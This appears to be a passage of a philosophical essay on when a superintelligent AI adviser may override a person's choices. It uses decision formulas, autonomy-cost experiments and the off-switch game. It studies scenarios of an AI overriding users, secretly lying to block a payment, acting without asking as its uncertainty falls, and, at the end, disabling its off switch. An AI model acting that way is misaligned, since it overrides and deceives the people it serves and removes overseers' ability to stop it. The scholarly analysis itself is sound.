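*Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) weighs the harm to both groups of patients in one calculation. The usual statistical standard allows an ineffective drug a 2.5% chance of passing its trial, whatever the disease. The paper's Bayesian method starts with the probability, before the trial, that the drug works, and assigns a level of harm to each kind of error. A false approval exposes patients to side effects for no benefit, and a false rejection leaves them with an untreated disease, whose severity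 is taken from data on the burden of disease in the United States. The method then finds the trial design and approval standard with the lowest expected harm.

For pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal and had no good treatment, the best rate of false approvals to allow was 23.9% to 27.8%, about ten times the usual standard. For prostate cancer, which is far less deadly, it was 1.2% to 1.5%, so by these figures the usual standard is slightly too lenient.

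A simplified trial shows how severity has this effect. Suppose the trial gives each drug a score with a standard deviation of 1. Drugs that don't work score 0 on average, drugs that work score 2.8, and before the trial half of all drugs work. The agency approves a drug if its score is above a cut-off, k. Let F be the cost of a false approval and M the cost of a false rejection. At the best cut-off, approving and rejecting have the same expected cost. A score of k is e^(2.8k − 3.92) times as likely from a drug that works as from one that does not, so the two expected costs are equal when

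e^(2.8k − 3.92) = F / M.

Taking logarithms and solving for k gives

k = 1.4 + ln(F/M) / 2.8.

The cut-off falls as M, the cost of a false rejection, rises.

| Cost of a false rejection | Cut-off | Useless drugs approved | Working drugs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-fifth of a false approval | 1.97 | 2.4% | 20% |
| Equal to a false approval | 1.40 | 8% | 8% |
| Five times a false approval | 0.83 | 20% | 2.4% |

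An agency that ran this trial for every disease, always with a false-approval rate near 2.5%, would in effect treat a false approval as about five times as bad as a false rejection. That might be right for a mild rash, but it is hard to defend for a disease that kills most patients within a year or so. In the last row, the agency approves about 20 of every 100 useless drugs and 98 of every 100 working ones, so about 17% of the drugs it approves are useless, not 20%.

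A different prior probability would change the answers. The calculation also supports overriding less than it may seem to, because patients can still decline an approved drug. A regulator that rejects a good drug overrides the patients who would have chosen it, which in the adviser's terms is a wrongful intervention. For pancreatic cancer, counting the unseen losses is therefore an argument for giving people more choice, whereas in the restaurant case, helping means taking a choice away. The analysis carries over only in how it counts losses, giving each the same weight whether or not anyone can identify the person who suffers it.

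### Causing harm and allowing it

Even a full count of these losses might overstate their moral weight, because many people think that causing a harm is worse than allowing it. The adviser only fails to prevent the loss when it lets a bad restaurant go ahead, whereas it causes the loss when it wrongly blocks one.

The philosopher Philippa Foot imagined rescuers driving to save five people from a rising tide. If the rescuers leave behind one person who needs help elsewhere, they let him die, and this seems permissible. If the one person is trapped on a narrow road and they drive over him to reach the five, they kill him, and this seems wrong, even though one person dies and five live in both cases. James Rachels used another pair of cases to argue that killing is not in itself worse than letting die. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath for an inheritance. Jones plans to do the same to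 his own cousin, but the boy slips, hits his head and drowns while Jones watches. Jones has only let the boy die, yet he seems no better than Smith.

Suppose the adviser discounts the harms it allows, and let w be the weight it gives them relative to the harms it causes. The threshold for overriding becomes C_I / (C_I + w × C_D). With C_I = 60 and C_D = 40, the threshold is 0.6 at full weight, 0.75 at half weight and 0.86 at quarter weight. A forecast of 0.8 therefore justifies blocking the restaurant at half weight but not at quarter weight.

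The psychologists Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron regard this kind of discount as an example of "omission bias", a preference for harmful omissions over less harmful acts. In *Reluctance to Vaccinate* (1990), they asked people to imagine a flu epidemic that would kill 10 in every 10,000 children, and a vaccine that would prevent the flu but kill some children. A parent who wants only to give her child the best chance of surviving should accept any vaccine that kills fewer than 10 in 10,000. Many people would not. Among those who were reluctant, the highest risk they would accept averaged about 5 in 10,000. They were treating a death from the vaccine as about twice as bad as a death from flu, which gives a flu death a weight of one half.

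The experiment alone cannot prove that the preference is irrational. A parent may feel that killing her child would be worse than failing to save him, and calling this a bias assumes that only the risk of death should matter. But the child doesn't benefit from his parent's clear conscience. If she refuses a vaccine that carries a 6 in 10,000 risk of death, he faces a 10 in 10,000 risk instead.

Foot's example is different because it involves several people. The man on the road would die for the benefit of others, and he can object that his life is not theirs to sacrifice. In the vaccine and restaurant examples, one person bears both risks. The woman can object that it is her own money, but not that the adviser is sacrificing her for somebody else. The distinction between causing and allowing harm is therefore much weaker in paternalistic cases.

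It does not remove the distinction altogether, because the adviser has many users. If the adviser blocks 100 women with the same forecast, it harms the 20 whose restaurants would have been good and protects the other 80. The policy treats the women alike in advance, since each has the same 20% chance of being among those harmed, but those 20 end up losing good restaurants so that the others can be protected. The strength of their complaint depends partly on whether they would have accepted the policy beforehand.

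It is also unclear which of the adviser's options counts as an action. In the restaurant case, deferring means sending the money, and blocking may mean doing nothing. Another bank might send the payment automatically at noon unless the adviser cancels it. The woman gives the same instruction and faces the same risks at both banks, so it would be strange if the importance of her losses depended on how the payment software was designed. It is more plausible to distinguish the options by whose decision produces the result. A payment that goes through is the woman's decision, even if the adviser sends it, whereas a blocked payment is the adviser's decision.

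### An agent that must choose a policy

The legal scholars Cass Sunstein and Adrian Vermeule argued in *Is Capital Punishment Morally Required?* (2005) that the distinction between causing deaths and allowing them has little or no force for governments. Some economists had claimed that each execution deters several murders. If that is true, Sunstein and Vermeule wrote, a state without the death penalty cannot defend itself by saying that it kills nobody and merely allows the extra murders. A private person can stay out of other people's affairs, but a government has to choose some policy on punishment, and each possible policy leads to some deaths. Other researchers soon attacked the evidence on deterrence, but the moral argument is conditional and does not depend on that evidence.

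The legal scholar Carol Steiker replied that an execution is a purposeful killing, while a state that refuses to execute does not intend the murders it fails to prevent. Having to choose a policy does not make all the policies morally alike. A government must have some rule about interrogating prisoners, for example, but that does not mean a rule permitting torture should be judged only by how many lives it saves.

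Part of Sunstein and Vermeule's argument does apply to a superintelligent adviser. A passer-by can say that he did not notice the danger or had somewhere else to be, but an adviser that reads every payment instruction and forecasts what will follow has neither excuse. Its developers must decide in advance what it does when p is 0.6, 0.8 or 0.99. If they choose the rule "never block", they are responsible for that choice. They can estimate the resulting losses and must include them in the comparison, even though the adviser did nothing.

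The argument does not show that allowing a woman to invest is morally the same as taking her money. The murder victims in Sunstein and Vermeule's example did not consent and have a claim on the state's protection, whereas the woman has asked for the transfer. If the adviser warns her honestly and the restaurant then fails, she may wish the adviser had stopped her, but she can hardly complain that it did as she asked. Her consent gives the adviser a reason to defer, and a government that fails to prevent a murder has no equivalent reason. The adviser's reason is weaker if she was misinformed or under pressure, and it disappears if a swindler tricked her into giving the instruction.

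In *The Storrs Lectures*, Sunstein calls "choice architecture", the background against which people decide, "pervasive and inevitable". A cafeteria has to put some food at eye level, and an adviser has to show some option first. This is a good reply to anyone who wants an adviser with no influence, but it can't justify blocking a payment, because the adviser doesn't have to do that.

Sunstein and Vermeule's view also has much more far-reaching consequences for an adviser that could always act. Moral philosophers often object that if allowing harm were as bad as causing it, people would have to spend their whole lives preventing harm. That objection is weak when applied to a machine that never tires. The burden would fall instead on the people it watches, because every cigarette, late night and unwise text message would become a harm that the adviser must either prevent or justify allowing.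 Even if each decision passed the test on its own costs, the woman would still end up needing the adviser's permission for most of what she does in a day.

It is better to give C_D its full weight and count whatever is objectionable about interference as a cost of overriding. The two methods can produce the same threshold. If C_I is 60 and C_D is 40, halving C_D gives 0.75, and so does raising C_I to 120. But a discount on C_D understates her losses, and it applies equally to a covert block and to an open one that she can appeal. A separate cost of overriding can differ between the two. An adviser that uses both methods for the same objection will count it twice and defer too often.

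## What is lost when a person is overridden

The woman can lose something even when the override is correct. She keeps her savings, but the adviser has decided, against her instruction, how she will spend the next four years. The autonomy cost, A, is the harm she suffers from being overridden, apart from how the decision turns out. It may include the humiliation of having her decision reversed and the loss of control itself. She bears A whether or not the adviser was right, but loses a good restaurant only if it was wrong.

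### Adding the autonomy cost to the rule

Until now C_I and C_D have been whole differences between two outcomes, so any autonomy cost sat inside both, raising C_I and lowering C_D. It is clearer to take it out. C_I then covers only the good plan she loses, and C_D only what a successful override saves her. Overriding now has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_I + A, so the adviser does better by overriding when

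p × C_D > (1 − p) × C_I + A.

Solving for p as before gives the new threshold:

p* = (C_I + A) / (C_I + C_D).

In the restaurant case C_I is 60 and C_D is 40. If A is 10, the threshold rises from 0.6 to 0.7, and a forecast of 0.8 still justifies blocking the transfer. If A is 20, the threshold is 0.8, equal to the forecast. If A is 40, the threshold is 1 and even a certain forecast cannot justify the block, because an override can save her at most 40 units.

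The same A matters much more when less is at stake.

| A | Small choice (C_I = 6, C_D = 4) | Restaurant (C_I = 60, C_D = 40) | Large choice (C_I = 600, C_D = 400) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.602 |
| 10 | Never override | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| 40 | Never override | Never override | 0.64 |

This partly answers the worry about an adviser that intervenes over every late night and unwise text message, because even a modest A would stop it from overriding most such choices. But A is probably smaller for less important choices, since being overruled about a film hurts less than being overruled about a marriage. If A were always a tenth of C_I + C_D, it would raise the threshold by 0.1 whatever the stakes.

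### What people pay to decide for themselves

Mill thought A was well above zero. In *On Liberty* he called individuality one of the elements of well-being, and he held that a sensible person's own way of arranging his life is best because it is his own, even if another way would be better in itself. Economists have tried to put a price on deciding for oneself. People usually want control because they expect to choose well, so an experiment has to separate the value of deciding from the value of a better result.

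In the experiment in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Bartling, Fehr and Herz, 2014), whoever held the decision right chose how much effort to put into a project, and the result affected other people's earnings too. Participants wanted to keep the right even when it cost them money. Some may have been paying for power over others, which the woman with the restaurant does not have. But Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux (2020) tested several possible motives in France and Japan and found that only a desire for self-reliance explained the value people placed on control. Neither power nor independence from others played a significant part.

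Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014), in *The Control Premium*, had people choose between betting on their own answer to a quiz question and betting on a partner's answer to another. They also asked each participant how likely each answer was to be correct. If participants had cared only about money, their estimates would have led them to bet on themselves 56.4% of the time. They did so 64.9% of the time, and on average were willing to sacrifice 8% to 15% of their expected earnings from the bets to stay in control. Overconfidence cannot explain the gap, because the 56.4% is calculated from the participants' own estimates, including any overconfidence in them.

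In the working-paper version of their study, Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2012) report on 108 participants who could win $20 from a bet, and estimate the average premium for control at $0.62 to $1.19. On the more cautious of their two estimates, 45 of the 69 people whose choices followed a consistent pattern paid nothing for control, 18 paid to keep it and 6 paid to give it up. People almost always took a bet that was more than 20 percentage points likelier to win than the alternative, whether it depended on their own answer or someone else's.

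In *Choosing (not) to choose*, Freundt, Herz and Kopp (2026) offered 1,422 people online a series of choices between lotteries, to find two that each person valued equally. They then measured how much each person would pay to pick one of the two herself, or to have somebody else pick. Because she liked both equally, she could gain nothing from picking except the act of choosing. On average, people paid 5% of the expected value to choose. Just over half (53.8%) paid to choose, giving up 14% on average, and 27.1% paid an average of 9% to have someone else do it.

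For this 27.1%, A looks negative, which would lower the threshold for overriding them. But someone who dislikes choosing can let the adviser decide, and the adviser then overrides nobody. The woman has already chosen, and even if she disliked having to choose, it wouldn't follow that she wants her choice reversed.

It also matters who decides instead. When Freundt and colleagues replaced the human delegate with a coin toss, the average payment fell by half, so people may partly be resisting another person's judgement. Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf (2025), in *Delegating in the Age of AI*, let participants delegate hiring and forecasting decisions to an AI agent or a human one. Participants delegated too little to both, even after learning that the agents performed better, but they were more willing to delegate to the AI. If that willingness extends to overrides, A may be somewhat smaller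 for an AI system than for a human official who blocks the same payment.

Suppose the woman's A is 5% to 15% of the 100 units in C_I + C_D. The threshold would then be between 0.65 and 0.75, and the adviser should still block the restaurant at 0.8. But these laboratory figures may be a poor guide to her loss. She may have wanted her own kitchen for twenty years, and few people care that much about a $20 quiz bet. Freundt and colleagues warn that the preference may depend heavily on context, and Freundt and Herz, in *A Cross-Country Study of Preferences for Choice Autonomy*, found stark differences among nine countries. *Beyond algorithm aversion* (2025) reports three experiments in which 841 participants weighed control against better results differently in financial and romantic contexts.

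The experiments also put a price on something milder than an override. Participants gave up a choice in advance, for a benefit they had accepted, whereas the adviser would reverse a decision the woman had already made, over her protest. A price also measures how much people want something, which equals what they lose without it only if welfare consists in getting what one wants. Owens and colleagues similarly note that losing money through a false belief plainly makes a person worse off, but that it is unclear whether spending money on control does.

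### Skill, candour and plans

Some of the harm of overriding a person builds up over years, so a short experiment could not measure it. Mill compared judgement to a muscle that grows stronger only with use. In *Efficacious and Ethical Public Paternalism*, Hausman (2018) warns that shielding people from their mistakes may leave them less able to manage their own lives. An adviser that blocks all of the woman's weak investments, for example, may keep her from learning to recognise them.

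An adviser that judges each decision separately would wrongly respond to a person's loss of practice by overriding her more. Suppose she would make mistakes in 50% of her large financial decisions with practice and 75% without it. An adviser that overrides when the chance of a mistake exceeds 70% would leave the typical decision alone in the first case and override it in the second, even though its own earlier overrides had caused her to lose practice.

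How much the lost skill matters depends partly on whether she will always have the adviser. Few people suffer because they cannot navigate by the stars. But deciding what to want from the next ten years is harder to hand over than navigation, and she will be worse at it if nothing has ever depended on her answer. Deferring to her does not fully protect the skill either, because she could also lose it by always taking good advice. The adviser could withhold its forecasts to give her more practice, but that can also be paternalistic. In Hausman's example, a student named Martha refuses to help Mary with a maths problem because she thinks Mary will benefit from solving it alone.

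Overriding people also discourages candour. A patient who expects to be committed if she admits to suicidal thoughts has a reason to hide them. Likewise, a woman who knows that her adviser blocks restaurants may open an account elsewhere to avoid the block, and then she won't get its warning either.

Suppose 100 women have plans that the adviser gives a 0.8 chance of being mistaken, and a warning alone persuades 20 of the 80 who are mistaken to withdraw. That saves 20 × 40 = 800 units. An adviser that warns and then blocks everyone who persists also saves the other 60, for 2,400 more. But it loses 1,200 units by preventing 20 good restaurants, and another 800 by imposing an A of 10 on each of the 80 women it blocks. The net gain is 1,200 units, or 12 per woman, compared with 8 per woman for warnings alone. However, if more than a third of the women conceal their plans from the adviser that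 blocks, and so get no help, warnings alone do more good.

No one seems to have measured concealment of this kind, but people cooperate more readily with systems they can overrule. In *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*, Normann, Rulié and colleagues (2025) found that participants delegated pricing decisions significantly more often when they could override the algorithm. According to *Don't patronize me! An experiment on preferences for authorship*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey observed in 2016 that people avoided algorithms that predicted outcomes far better than they did, unless they could slightly alter the result.

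People who expect to be overruled also plan differently. The woman may never look for premises, or may propose a sandwich counter because the adviser will probably allow it. Or she may become careless, trusting the adviser to catch anything serious. Her promises also become less reliable, so a landlord who knows that the adviser can recall her deposit has reason to prefer another tenant.

These losses fall on choices that the adviser never touches, so the benefits of a few overrides have to make up for all of them. If she loses half a unit per choice because an override is possible, and the adviser overrides one choice in 50, each override has to do an extra 25 units of good. With costs of 60 and 40 and an A of 10, the average p needed to justify the overrides rises from 0.7 to 0.95. An adviser that announced narrow grounds for overriding, and kept to them, would cause less of this loss than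 one that might step in anywhere.

### Overrides that nobody notices

A covert override seems to avoid much of this. If the woman believes the lie that the landlord has let the premises to someone else, she is disappointed for a few weeks and stays in her office job. She feels no humiliation, because she never learns that the adviser interfered.

On simple hedonism, an interference that she never feels does her no harm in itself, so A is zero and the threshold is 0.6. If an open refusal would upset her by 10 units, the threshold for refusing openly is 0.7. So at a forecast of 0.65, hedonism implies that the adviser should lie to her but not refuse her openly. Many people would see this as a reason to doubt hedonism.

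Under desire theories, the answer is different if she wants to run her own life. The lie frustrates that desire even if she never finds out, just as a husband's secret affair frustrates his wife's desire for a faithful husband. How much she loses depends on how much she cares, and someone who does not mind who decides could lose nothing. A hypothetical objection is weaker evidence than a settled desire, but an adviser that hides an override because she would be furious to discover it has a good idea that she wants to decide for herself.

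If autonomy or knowledge is good for a person whether or not she cares about it, as some objective list theories hold, then she loses something when an adviser secretly overrides her. She may lose more than if it had overridden her openly, because she also ends up with a false belief about why her life went as it did. If welfare instead consists in exercising human capacities, she has still deliberated, but her deliberation had no effect on what happened, so she has lost part of what makes practical reasoning worth exercising.

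An adviser that is unsure which theory is right can average over them if it can measure them all in the same units. If it has 40% credence in simple hedonism and 60% in theories on which the lie makes her 20 units worse off, A is 12 and the threshold is 0.72.

Even a hedonist has to consider the chance that she discovers the lie. If that chance is 5% and discovery would cause her 200 units of distress and mistrust, it adds 10 units to the expected cost of lying, which removes the lie's whole advantage over an open refusal. The lie also prevents her from appealing, so she cannot correct the adviser when it is wrong, and this raises C_I as well as A.

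The philosopher Seana Shiffrin, whom Hausman discusses, argues that paternalism is distinctive because one person substitutes her judgement for another's and circumvents the other's will. Neither requires force, and Shiffrin does not think the wrong depends on how the person feels. On her account, the lie about the landlord is clearly paternalistic, and the fact that it stayed hidden does not excuse it.

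### Autonomy as a limit on the calculation

If Shiffrin is right, autonomy may not belong in the formula at all. Under the formula, a large enough benefit can outweigh the woman's authority over her own life. Many antipaternalists think this authority instead determines who may do the weighing.

Feinberg compared personal sovereignty, a person's authority over their own life, to the sovereignty of a state. A foreign patrol that crosses a border for ten minutes violates the state's sovereignty, however little damage the soldiers do. Begon's *Recent Work on Paternalism* quotes Feinberg as saying that "there is no such thing as a 'trivial interference' with personal sovereignty". On this view, blocking a voluntary purchase of a bad sandwich would be wrong even if A in that case were a hundredth of a unit.

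A related proposal is that her autonomy gives the adviser an exclusionary reason, which is a reason not to act on certain other reasons. A judge who is convinced by an inadmissible confession still must not convict on the strength of it. Similarly, the adviser may correctly believe that she is bad at judging restaurants, and it wrongs her only if it blocks the money because of that belief. Begon presents this as a possible answer to critics who point out that everyone reasons badly at times. The exclusionary reason rules out acting on distrust of a person's judgement even when that distrust is justified.

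Begon also describes Daniel Groll's approach, in which an incompetent person's wishes are one factor in deciding her treatment, while a competent person's wishes decide it. An adviser that counts a competent woman's refusal as 10 units of A is treating her as Groll would treat someone incompetent.

Treating a person's sovereignty as a limit on what an adviser may do is different from treating an override as a very great harm. Suppose that blocking a woman's loan today would spare her two later overrides, because the debt would lead to the trouble that prompts them. If overrides are merely bad, the adviser should block the loan, since one override is better than two. If her sovereignty is a limit, the adviser must not block it, even to prevent more overrides later. Mill was less strict. He would not let people sell themselves into slavery, because of the freedom they would lose afterwards.

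The experiments on control do not refute the sovereignty view. Participants sold control when the price was high enough, but it was theirs to sell. Their willingness to sell does not entitle someone else to take control without their consent, even if that person pays for it, just as a man's willingness to sell his house for $300,000 does not entitle a stranger to move in and leave him the money.

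A more serious difficulty is deciding which choices the limit protects. Few decisions are fully voluntary, so somebody has to set Feinberg's bar for "voluntary enough", and Begon warns that distrust of certain groups or choices could influence where it is set. Some people also value impulsive decisions, so a strict test could lead the adviser to interfere with people who are living as they intend. Moving autonomy out of the formula therefore still requires a threshold, but for voluntariness instead of p.

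Someone who accepts the limit should also exclude the wrong of crossing it from A. Distress, weaker skills and lost candour are welfare losses and belong in the formula, but adding more for the violation itself would count the same objection twice.

### Conly's case for coercion

The philosopher Sarah Conly rejects the limit and thinks most people overrate autonomy. In *Against Autonomy* (2013), she argues that we respect people's choices because we believe they are rational agents, well suited to directing their own lives, and that psychologists and behavioural economists have shown this is often false. She would ban cigarettes, shrink restaurant portions and limit how much debt people can run up. She thinks leaving someone to suffer irreparable harm from an error in thinking is a poor way of showing that the person matters.

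Her main example is a man about to drink anti-freeze because he thinks it is a sports drink. She would warn him, and if he refused to believe her, she would pull his arm away. She claims that many everyday choices are essentially like his, and that whether paternalism is permissible depends only on the balance of costs and benefits. She counts the psychological burden of interference as a cost, so her view fits the extended formula with a small A.

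The formula shows that the anti-freeze case would still be persuasive if A were large. Suppose the man loses 1 unit if someone wrongly takes away a harmless drink, 10,000 if he drinks the poison, and 10 from being overridden, which is A. The threshold for overriding him is then 11/10,001, or about 0.1%. Increasing A to 1,000 raises it only to about 10%. The man also wants exactly what his rescuer wants for him and has just one fact wrong. In the restaurant case, the good plan is worth 60 units to the woman, and she may be pursuing something she values and the adviser does not.

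Conly's argument that people choose badly also leaves out part of what they value. Participants in a study by Freundt and colleagues paid to choose between lotteries they liked equally, so they were not paying for the results of good judgement. Evidence that people choose badly does not show that they are mistaken to want to choose. Conly can reply that this is still only a preference, which a larger benefit may outweigh.

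She argues that paternalism doesn't license rule by the clever, because bad reasoning is a general human weakness and gives no group a claim to power over the others. She wants an elected government to pass paternalistic laws. A superintelligent adviser can't use this argument, because by hypothesis it reasons better than everyone it advises. Her case for coercion would still apply to it, but without the equality she relies on to keep coercion safe.

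### Limits that give way

On a view between Feinberg's and Conly's, we must normally defer to a competent person's choice but may override it if the harm is great enough. Philosophers call moral views with this structure threshold deontology.

The adviser could apply it by overriding someone only when the expected gain, p × C_D − (1 − p) × C_I, is more than a minimum, T. But this is the extended rule with T in place of A, so it permits exactly the same overrides as an autonomy cost of that size, though the reason for them is different.

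A limit on C_D makes more difference. Suppose the adviser may override a voluntary choice only when the harm at stake, C_D, is above 1,000 units and p is above p*. Take a choice with a C_D of 40, a C_I of zero and an A of 10. The extended rule permits an override once p is above 0.25, but the limit forbids it even when p is 1. The limit also rules out an override in the restaurant case, but not in the anti-freeze case.

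Conly objects that nobody can say where the line falls between harms that justify interference and harms that don't. If death justifies it, she asks whether brain damage or paralysis does too. She also doubts that immediacy should matter, since cancer from a carcinogen is as bad as an injury in a crash. Her objection about the line is weaker than it looks, because a speed limit is useful even though nothing changes morally between 70 and 71 miles an hour. Immediacy matters indirectly, because a distant harm leaves more time to persuade the person, but the delay doesn't make the harm any smaller.

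However, the size of the harm cannot be the only test. A Jehovah's Witness who refuses a blood transfusion may die, as may the man who drinks anti-freeze, yet doctors generally accept the refusal of a competent adult who understands it. The man would thank his rescuer once he read the label, whereas the Witness already knows that she may die and has decided that something else matters more. If high stakes can justify overriding a person, they should do so much more readily when she has a fact wrong than when she and the adviser disagree about what matters most in her life.

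## What a person's own choice tells the adviser

Mill wrote in *On Liberty* that the strongest argument against interfering in purely personal conduct was that the interference would probably be wrong. He argued that ordinary people know far more about their own feelings and circumstances than anyone else can, while outsiders rely on general assumptions that may be false or may not fit the person. In the adviser's terms, Mill thought an outsider's p should seldom be high. A person's choice is evidence that what she chose is good for her, because she chose it with knowledge that nobody else has.

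The woman with the restaurant has an opinion about whether it will last and knows what she hopes to get from it. A superintelligent adviser can forecast the restaurant's revenue much better than she can, so it learns little about that from her choice, but it may learn a lot about what she wants.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) puts this kind of reasoning into mathematics to work out when a machine has a reason to let a person switch it off. A robot with a fixed goal usually has a reason to disable its switch, because it cannot reach the goal once it is off. The robot in the game instead aims to do what is best for a human, and it is unsure what that is.

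The robot is considering an action that would change the human's welfare by U, which may be negative. She knows the value of U, but the robot does not. The robot moves first and has three options. It can act without asking, which is worth U to her. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can tell her its plan and wait for her to either allow the action, which is worth U, or switch the robot off, which is worth 0. The robot's payoff is always the same as hers.

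In the restaurant case, the action is to block the transfer. If the restaurant is bad for her, U is 40 because she is spared C_D. If it is good, U is −60 because she loses C_I. Switching off corresponds to paying without comment, and waiting corresponds to warning her and then deferring. Suppose p is 0.8 and she always judges correctly once she hears the forecast.

| | The restaurant is good for her | The restaurant is bad for her | Expected gain |
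|---|---|---|---|
| **Block the transfer** | −60 | 40 | 20 |
| **Pay without comment** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Warn her and let her decide** | 0 (she insists) | 40 (she withdraws) | 32 |

Theorem 1 of the paper generalises this result. If the human is rational, meaning that she lets the action go ahead when U is zero or more and stops it otherwise, then waiting is never worse on average than acting or switching off. If the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative, waiting is strictly better than both.

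If the robot waits for her decision, she gets U when U is positive and 0 when it is negative. She avoids all the losses she would suffer if the robot acted at once, and keeps all the gains she would miss if it switched itself off. Waiting is therefore never worse than either alternative.

This holds however confident the robot is. If p were 0.99, blocking the transfer would gain the woman 39 units on average, and asking her would gain 39.6. Her answer gives the robot free evidence about U, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare the result to a theorem that free evidence never lowers the expected value of a decision.

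The result depends on a connection between her decision and her welfare. A robot gains nothing by letting lightning switch it off, because lightning is as likely to stop a good action as a bad one. The case for asking her weakens as her judgement becomes less related to her welfare.

### How often she can be wrong

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) works through an example from a 2019 book by Stuart Russell, who worked on the game. Alice has an AI assistant that can book her an expensive hotel. The assistant doesn't know how she feels about such hotels, and it thinks U, the value of the booking to her, is equally likely to be anywhere from −40 to 60. Booking without asking therefore has an expected value of 10.

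Suppose the assistant asks. There is a 60% chance that U is positive, in which case Alice approves and the booking is worth 30 on average. There is a 40% chance that U is negative, in which case she refuses and gets 0. Asking is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18.

Now suppose Alice gives the wrong answer with probability e. She wrongly refuses a share e of the good bookings, which costs her 18e on average. She also wrongly accepts a share e of the bad ones. These have a probability of 40% and an average value of −20, so accepting them costs 8e. Asking is now worth

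18 − 18e − 8e = 18 − 26e.

This is more than 10 as long as e is below 8/26, or about 31%, so the assistant should let Alice decide even if she is wrong almost a third of the time.

But the limit depends on how uncertain the assistant is about U. Suppose it has learned more about Alice and now thinks that U lies between −10 and 30. The average is still 10. If Alice judged perfectly, asking would be worth 0.75 × 15 = 11.25. With errors, it is worth 11.25 − 12.5e, which is better than booking at once only if e is below 10%.

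| What the assistant believes about U | Booking without asking | Asking a perfect judge | Asking is better if e is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 | 31% |
| −10 to 30 | 10 | 11.25 | 10% |
| −1 to 21 | 10 | 10.02 | 0.2% |

Alice judges just as well in the last row as in the first, and the hotel is worth the same on average. The only reason she no longer has a say is that the assistant knows her better.

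### When she insists

The same calculation applies to the restaurant. With C_I = 60, C_D = 40 and p = 0.8, warning the woman and letting her decide is worth 32 − 44e, and blocking the transfer is worth 20. The adviser should let her decide if e is below about 27%.

We can also reach this figure by working out what the adviser learns when the woman hears the forecast and still wants to go ahead. Suppose 100 women receive the same forecast, 80 of them are making a mistake, and each of the 100 has a 0.2 probability of responding wrongly to the warning. Of the 80, 64 withdraw and 16 persist. Of the other 20, four withdraw and 16 persist. So 32 women persist, and only half of them are mistaken. The forecast of 0.8 was right before the adviser spoke to them, but p is now 0.5 for a woman who persists. That is below the threshold of 0.6, so the money should go through.

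If the women respond wrongly with probability 0.3, then 24 mistaken women persist along with 14 who are right. For a woman who persists, p is then 0.63, and the adviser should block the transfer. An autonomy cost of 10 would raise the threshold to 0.7, and the adviser should then let her go ahead.

An adviser that fixes p before it talks to people and never updates it will therefore override many people it should leave alone. How much a person's insistence should count depends on how well it separates good choices from bad ones. If someone always insists, her insistence is no evidence either way, so her p stays at 0.8. The adviser would then defer to people with a good record of taking advice and override stubborn people with identical plans, because the stubborn people's choices are weaker evidence. This result is uncomfortable, since Feinberg's sovereignty belongs equally to both.

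### Noisy judgement

A single error rate is a simplification. It makes people as likely to be wrong about their life savings as about a sandwich. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a model in which mistakes become rarer as the stakes rise. The human lets the action go ahead with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−U/β)),

where exp is the exponential function and β measures how noisy her judgement is. If β is close to 0 she is almost always right, and if it is very large she might as well toss a coin. With β = 10, she makes the right decision 73% of the time when U is 10 and 99% of the time when U is 50.

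These mistakes do less damage. In the first hotel example, with β = 10, Alice would be wrong about 14% of the time, and asking her would be worth about 16.5. With a constant error rate of 14%, asking her would be worth only 14.4.

The model probably makes people's choices look more reliable than they are. It assumes that errors are random and occur mostly when little is at stake, whereas Stutzer and Odermatt found systematic errors in how people expected to feel after major life events. An adviser should defer less if people's errors on large decisions are common and tend in the same direction. It could also correct for a known bias when interpreting a person's answer and still learn from the answer.

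Theorem 2 shows how the adviser's ignorance and the person's reliability combine. It assumes that the robot's beliefs about U follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Then

Δ = σ² E[π′] − |μ| Pr(C).

Δ is the advantage of waiting over the better of the robot's other two options, so the robot should wait when Δ is positive. μ is the average of the robot's beliefs about U, and |μ| is its size without the sign. The variance, σ², measures how uncertain the robot is about U. The function π gives the probability that the human lets the action go ahead for each value of U. Its slope, π′, is how much that probability rises when U rises by one unit, and E[π′] is that slope averaged over the robot's beliefs about U. Pr(C) is the probability that the human corrects the robot by deciding against what it would have done on its own.

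The term |μ| Pr(C) is what the robot would expect to lose if her corrections were random. The term σ² E[π′] is the value of the information in her decision, which is large only if the robot has much to learn and her decisions follow her welfare closely.

Suppose that μ is 10 and β is 10. If σ is 30, the average slope is about 0.011 and she corrects the robot 39% of the time, so

Δ = 900 × 0.011 − 10 × 0.39 = 9.9 − 3.9 = 6.0,

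and the robot should wait. If σ is 5, the average slope is about 0.019 and she corrects the robot 28% of the time, so

Δ = 25 × 0.019 − 10 × 0.28 = 0.5 − 2.8 = −2.3,

and the robot should act without asking. Her judgement is equally noisy in both cases.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate the second case with a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. It is clear what the car should do, and the toddler would be a poor judge of whether the car is doing it, so showing the toddler a big red off switch would be irresponsible. They say this applies only to people whose reasoning is limited, and not to an adult with a physical disability. But the formula has no separate term for adulthood, so if a system's σ is small enough, any adult who makes occasional mistakes is in the same position as the toddler.

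### A reason that fades as the adviser learns

On this account, Mill's argument gives an adviser a reason to defer only while the person knows something the adviser does not. That reason weakens as σ falls, and if the person is less than perfectly rational, it eventually becomes a reason to override them. The autonomy cost does not shrink as σ falls.

Designers might try to preserve the adviser's reason to defer by making it less sure of itself than its evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in simulations of a robot that receives a noisy signal of what its user wants. The robot produced the most value when it was exactly as uncertain as the evidence justified. More uncertainty made it more willing to wait but less useful, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from. In the restaurant example, an adviser that reports 0.6 when its evidence supports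 0.8 will let more restaurants open, both good and bad, and its warnings will be less accurate.

They also mention that the robot in the game can learn about U only from what the human does with the switch, a limitation that turned out to matter a great deal. If the robot had another source of information, it might disable the switch, learn what it needed, and then decide for itself.

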